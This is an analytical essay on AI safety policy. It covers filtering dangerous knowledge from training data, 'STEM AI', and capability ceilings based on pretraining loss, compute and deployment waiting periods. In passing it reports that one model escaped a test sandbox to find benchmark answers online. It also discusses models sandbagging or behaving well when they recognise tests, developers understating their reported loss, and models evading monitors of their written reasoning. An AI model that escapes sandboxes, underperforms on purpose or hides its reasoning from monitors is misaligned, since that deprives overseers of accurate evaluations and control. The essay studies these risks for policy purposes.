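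O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it agrees with the evidence so far. When other researchers filtered rude and hateful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. If the hypothesis is right, filtering would probably do little to reduce a model's tendency to cheat, since models can discover cheating for themselves during reinforcement learning.

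Persuasion may be the hardest ability to remove by filtering training data. A developer could remove sales manuals and books about propaganda, but people also persuade each other in novels, letters, court records and arguments about football. A model trained without any of that text would hardly work as a language model.

### Models that never learn about people

One proposal that accepts that consequence is "STEM AI", named after the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A developer would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields and never teach it about people. The developer would also use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was reasoning only about those problems.

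This approach is attractive because deceiving people requires some understanding of them. A model that doesn't know it has overseers, or what they would find convincing, would struggle to trick them. It would also struggle to reason, as a reward-seeker does, about what its graders want. It could still cheat by accident, like the boat-racing AI, but it would be less likely to plan a deception that lasts beyond a single task.

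A model that knows nothing about people could still produce something unsafe. A STEM AI could factor an RSA key or find an attack on a lattice-based encryption method without knowing that the numbers protect someone's secrets. Hubinger also doubted that leaving out people would be enough on its own, because a sufficiently strong problem solver might still develop goals that conflict with ours.

It would also be hard to keep information about people out of the training data. In nearly every mathematics paper, an author thanks colleagues and tries to persuade readers that the result matters. Even a library of Lean proofs contains comments and the names of mathematicians. A strict developer would have to use program-generated problems or remove the traces of people from everything else. A capable enough model might still infer from the choice of problems that somebody had chosen them, although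 it would have much less information about that person than any chatbot does.

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler had suggested another way to separate skill from knowledge. MDL stands for minimum description length, the smallest number of bits that can describe something. He proposed having AI systems develop other problem solvers and keeping the ones that were both capable and very compact. A program of a few megabytes is too small to hold an encyclopaedia, so a developer could be sure that it knew little about the world, however good it was at learning. The developer would then give each copy only the information it needed for one kind of problem.

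This approach is appealing because a developer could count the bits instead of trying to interpret the system's internal workings. Today's models have developed in nearly the opposite direction. They get their skill from enormous amounts of text and store it in the same weights as their knowledge. It may be possible to separate skill from knowledge, but the strongest systems offer no example of how to do it.

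### Specialists and generalists in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for a strong narrow system, because programs can generate problems and check the answers without any human text. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, came close to being a small STEM AI. Its language model trained from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated geometry proofs and no human solutions, so it could not have written a letter or broken into a computer. Together with a program that makes logical deductions, it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students.

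That summer, an improved version and a second specialised system, AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, together scored 28 of 42 points on the year's Olympiad problems. This was enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

General models overtook them within a year. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on the new problems, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. General models have since kept their lead on much harder problems, and the Riemann proof came from a version of Claude.

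A general model has some advantages in mathematics. It can read the literature, borrow a method from physics, write a program to test a conjecture and organise a long project. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof must have required a great deal of this kind of work. But the comparison isn't quite fair to specialised models, because companies have spent far more on general models, which they can sell to everybody. Nobody has trained a purely mathematical system on the same scale, so one might do as well.

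For now, a developer who wants the best mathematics has to start with a model whose training also covered people, computers and biology. This makes STEM AI less attractive as a source of great theorems than it looked in 2020. It could still suit someone who needs only moderately difficult proofs and would accept a weaker system to get one with no information about its users.

### Ways around the gap

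A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary, because they had learned to read and reason like any other model and lacked only the facts. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the summaries, no combination of defences worked.

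A search tool lets the model find such documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can use a search engine doesn't need the model to do it. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a project that depends on 500 papers in several languages, since an agent can read them all in an afternoon and a lone attacker can't. An agent may also search without permission. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to find the answers to a benchmark online.

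A deployment restriction can strengthen a capability limit. If a developer filters a model's training data and also blocks the model from using search tools and uploaded documents, users would have to supply the missing knowledge piece by piece in their own messages. Someone who stole the weights could connect the model to a search engine in minutes, so the protection for stolen copies would again depend on how hard the dangerous documents are to find.

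A model can regain a filtered ability without outside help by combining harmless knowledge. Suppose a developer removes every document about picking locks. The model has still read how manufacturers build locks, how springs behave and how tightly metal parts have to fit, and a good enough reasoner could work out how to open a lock from that. Filtering by subject can miss this danger because each passage may be harmless on its own. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their method removes text related to the forbidden subject, which isn't always the text that gives a model the ability. They suggest measuring how much each passage contributes to a dangerous ability and filtering on that basis. This would be a better target, but it could well remove harmless material too, such as textbooks on springs.

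Better reasoning also makes recombination easier, so a filter that keeps a subject out of a 7-billion-weight model might fail in a much stronger model trained on the same text. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model.

The last difficulty is that many people need the dangerous skill for good reasons. The 418 bug reports from the CPython project came from a model that was good at finding flaws, and a model without that ability would have left the bugs for someone else to find. Moonshot makes this argument for open models, saying they help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because few people outside a small number of laboratories need the most dangerous details.

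Rathi and Radford propose training two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and one that includes the missing subject for vetted users. The developer wouldn't need to train the second version from scratch, because teaching the subject to the filtered model would be reasonably cheap for a company that already has the text. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos, except that those two have the same weights. With Rathi and Radford's method, someone who stole the public version would get a model that lacked the ability. A well-informed thief would try to steal the other version, but the developer could keep it on far fewer computers.

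## Capping a model's overall capability

Some people want to limit a model's general ability, because a developer who filters subjects out of training one at a time has to know in advance which will be dangerous. Anthropic did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to hack, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot removed the security material from its later training. If dangerous skills grow out of general ability, each stronger model may have some that nobody has thought to remove.

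In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) defines "capability restraint" as the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He distinguishes it from safety progress, which lets developers build stronger models safely, and from risk evaluation, which they use to judge how much danger they are in. Most supporters of a capability ceiling want all three. The ceiling would stay in place until safety research caught up, and someone would have to determine when that had happened.

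### Pachocki's proposal

In his essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued that companies should use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. This fits his view that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, since loss measures how well it predicts. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them. One such tool might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Companies would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

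Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a maximum as benchmarks do when models solve every problem. A developer also knows it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

### What the number means

To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

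loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10% to the correct tokens in a four-token text. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4, or 1.15. Its perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, roughly what it would be if the model split its probability evenly among three tokens each time. If training raises the last token's probability from 10% to 40%, the loss falls to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

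The table applies this to OpenAI's models, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens. The last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The losses for the first two models are approximate and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The losses for the other three come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

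| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. So the typical probability is ten percentage points higher for a system that solves open problems than for a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation. Nobody could have inferred this difference in ability from the numbers alone. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

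This makes a limit hard to choose. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but if nobody can say which ones, a company that stops at 0.70 may stop much too early or slightly too late.

### METR and the sudden acceleration

A limit also has to come into force before companies pass it. Cotra and Denain, who found the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's progress, date the change to February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI would have a successor to its unreleased model with a loss of 0.70 in about eleven weeks, and one with a loss of 0.68 in four months. Reaching 0.70 at the old rate would take about a year and a half. Rival companies could easily take eleven weeks to agree on which text to use for measuring the loss.

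The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had described Spud, its March model, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text.

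Anthropic's losses give some support to the catch-up explanation. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a rate of about 0.043 a year since April. Seven months is a short time to judge a trend, but Anthropic's progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed, while OpenAI's became seven times faster. The sudden break in February therefore seems at least partly specific to OpenAI.

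The Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate as much as OpenAI's loss did, either. In a note of 5 December, which was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the idea. A model can improve by predicting each token better or by making better use of a long answer, and only the first lowers its loss. If METR is right, two models with the same loss could be quite different in ability, and a limit on loss would permit both or neither.

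### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. If companies had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which has a higher loss but is much more capable. This objection seems decisive against a limit on loss alone, but it is less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, because he also asked for "other measurements".

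The second is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A ceiling would give them a reason to do so, whereas companies normally want to look good on benchmarks. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by reporting a worse figure. Kaplan's examples include changing how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of pretraining, adding other goals to the training, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Later reinforcement learning could make up for any harm these methods did to the model.

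Even a cruder trick can change the loss a lot. Suppose a developer makes a model always reserve 10% of the probability for a meaningless token, and scales down every other probability to make room. The order of the real tokens stays the same, so a user who always takes the most likely one would probably never notice. But the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 0.866, nearly as high as GPT-4.5's. An inspector would catch this trick at once, but Kaplan's examples are harder to tell apart from ordinary engineering decisions.

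Comparing companies' losses is difficult even if everyone is honest. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, and even on the same text their figures might not be comparable, because their models can divide it into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 20 with an average of 0.95. The total losses are 20 and 19, so the second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens, but companies would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of all their training data.

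Kaplan's third objection is that companies could shift to reinforcement learning. They could take a small, cheap pretrained model and train it very intensively on tasks, or even move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Lorica raises a related problem. Companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, and when the limit rose, they might jump well past the level that the safety research had prepared for.

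Kaplan offers new evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Anthropic gave an automated alignment test to four models that had gone into post-training together. The models with stronger pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved well for that reason. The test also covers very few models, and it compares different amounts of pretraining, whereas the worry about a ceiling is that companies would use more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model.

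A serious argument for Pachocki's side is that limiting how far loss can fall would help preserve the written reasoning that monitors rely on. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan admits the problem and mentions that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that better pretraining will also improve the models that act as monitors. That may be true, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

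### A combination of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement. The first is a broad capability score for the model after all its training, such as the Epoch index. The second is internal tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. The third is how much AI speeds up AI research inside the company and how much of that work still involves people.

The broad score answers his first two objections fairly well. It includes gains from reinforcement learning, and a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie, which auditors are more likely to discover. Kaplan relies on embedded evaluators to make lying harder. These are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept them. They could also test unreleased models, which matters because Anthropic's strongest internal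 model scores 186.3 on the company's version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

But a score after training comes later than a loss after pretraining, and by the time evaluators find that a model is over the limit, its weights exist and somebody can steal them. A developer can reduce this problem by testing checkpoints during reinforcement learning and stopping as soon as one gets close to the limit. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested, so the score is only as reliable as the evaluators' ability to detect this.

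An average can also hide a dangerous skill. Suppose an index averages ten abilities and the limit is 60. A model that scores 50 on nine of them and 95 on hacking averages 54.5 and passes. A general ceiling therefore needs separate limits for the most dangerous skills, so some of the work of listing subjects remains.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, so that the law applies before superintelligence arrives. The ban would apply whether the traits came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. How much it covers depends on how the list defines them. Broad definitions would cover ordinary products, and the magazine Reason complained in November that the bill would criminalise today's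 AI. Narrow definitions would have the same weakness as filtering, since the dangerous trait may be one that nobody listed. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Limits on computation

Several rules use the amount of computation in a single training run as a rough measure of capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, often much less, including some that were the most capable in the world. Kaplan thinks training methods are improving so quickly that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Anthropic wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but better methods would eventually make that threshold too high as well.

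AI research still depends on computation, because companies use enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit could apply to the total computation a company uses to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then shift computation from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They don't think this delay would be enough, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

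Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computation. It also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

The auditor would need to know which work counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows AI progress if companies obey it, still works if they redescribe their projects to avoid it, and lets reasonable experts apply it without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions but leave no computation for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. They therefore exempt some activities, and accept that the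 definition will sometimes count harmless work, because missing a project that speeds up AI would be worse. They ignore work that needs little computation.

Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development, and a company could plausibly claim that exemption for a theorem prover because its only product would be proofs. But the coding experiments suggest that months of reinforcement learning on proofs and code could produce a strong general agent. Westover and Sheffield say that dropping the exemption might make their definition easier to apply. The spread of skill from mathematics and code to other tasks is a good reason to drop it, or at least to refuse it for any large training run.

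### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow frontier AI development.

Under these proposals, the government could block a model's commercial release, its use inside the company, or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. The first two powers restrict deployment, while blocking training limits capability. That limit would be flexible because officials could consider the model's loss, the amount of reinforcement learning and the results of tests on earlier models together. Lifland (2026),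 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects disputed judgement calls, since nobody can yet assess these risks precisely.

The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The limit restricts the new model's use without reducing its capabilities. It still affects capability indirectly, because the next model arrives later if its builders have to work with an older assistant.

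Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run causes a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

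elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also consider a "freeze", which sets a level of capability above which nobody may use a model for AI research at all. They judge caps on computation to be about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and the others help more in the long term.

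### Training on mathematics and code under a ceiling

Suppose a developer pretrains an ordinary model, stops just short of an agreed limit on loss, and then trains it for a year with reinforcement learning on only mathematics and code. The table gives a judgement of whether each measure would stop the model from becoming broadly capable.

| Measure | Limit on capability or use | Would it stop this model? |
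|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Capability | Only in part |
| Computation in one training run | Capability | Probably not, as training methods improve |
| Share of computation spent on capability work | Capability, by slowing research | It would delay the model, if proofs and code count |
| Broad tests after or during training | Capability if they halt training, use if they only block release | Yes, if they cover skills the developer didn't train |
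| Ban on listed traits | Capability | Only if the list includes what the model learns |
| Government power to block training | Capability | Yes, if officials foresee the result |
| Waiting period | Use | No, but it would slow the next model |

The limit on loss is more useful than Kaplan's first objection suggests. In the small experiments, practice at mathematics did little to improve performance in medicine. A ceiling on pretraining would restrict how much the model knew about medicine, law and people, and practice at proofs could not fully make up for that. The ceiling would do much less to prevent hacking and long computer tasks, the skills that practice at code improves most. A developer who adopted only this limit could therefore end up with a model that had limited general knowledge but was very good at breaking into networks.

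Broad tests look like the best single measure for this case if evaluators run them throughout reinforcement learning and include tasks far from mathematics and code. Evaluators could then use loss to decide when to start testing more often. If they tested only mathematics and code, they might halt a harmless specialist, such as a stronger AlphaGeometry, without learning anything about its other abilities.

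Any of these ceilings would also rule out some of the checkable work that the original proposal is meant to keep. OpenAI's models began to produce important new mathematics only once their loss fell to about 0.76, and by then they were also expert hackers. A ceiling strict enough to prevent the hacking might well prevent the mathematics too, unless somebody finds a way to train a specialist model that is just as good at mathematics.
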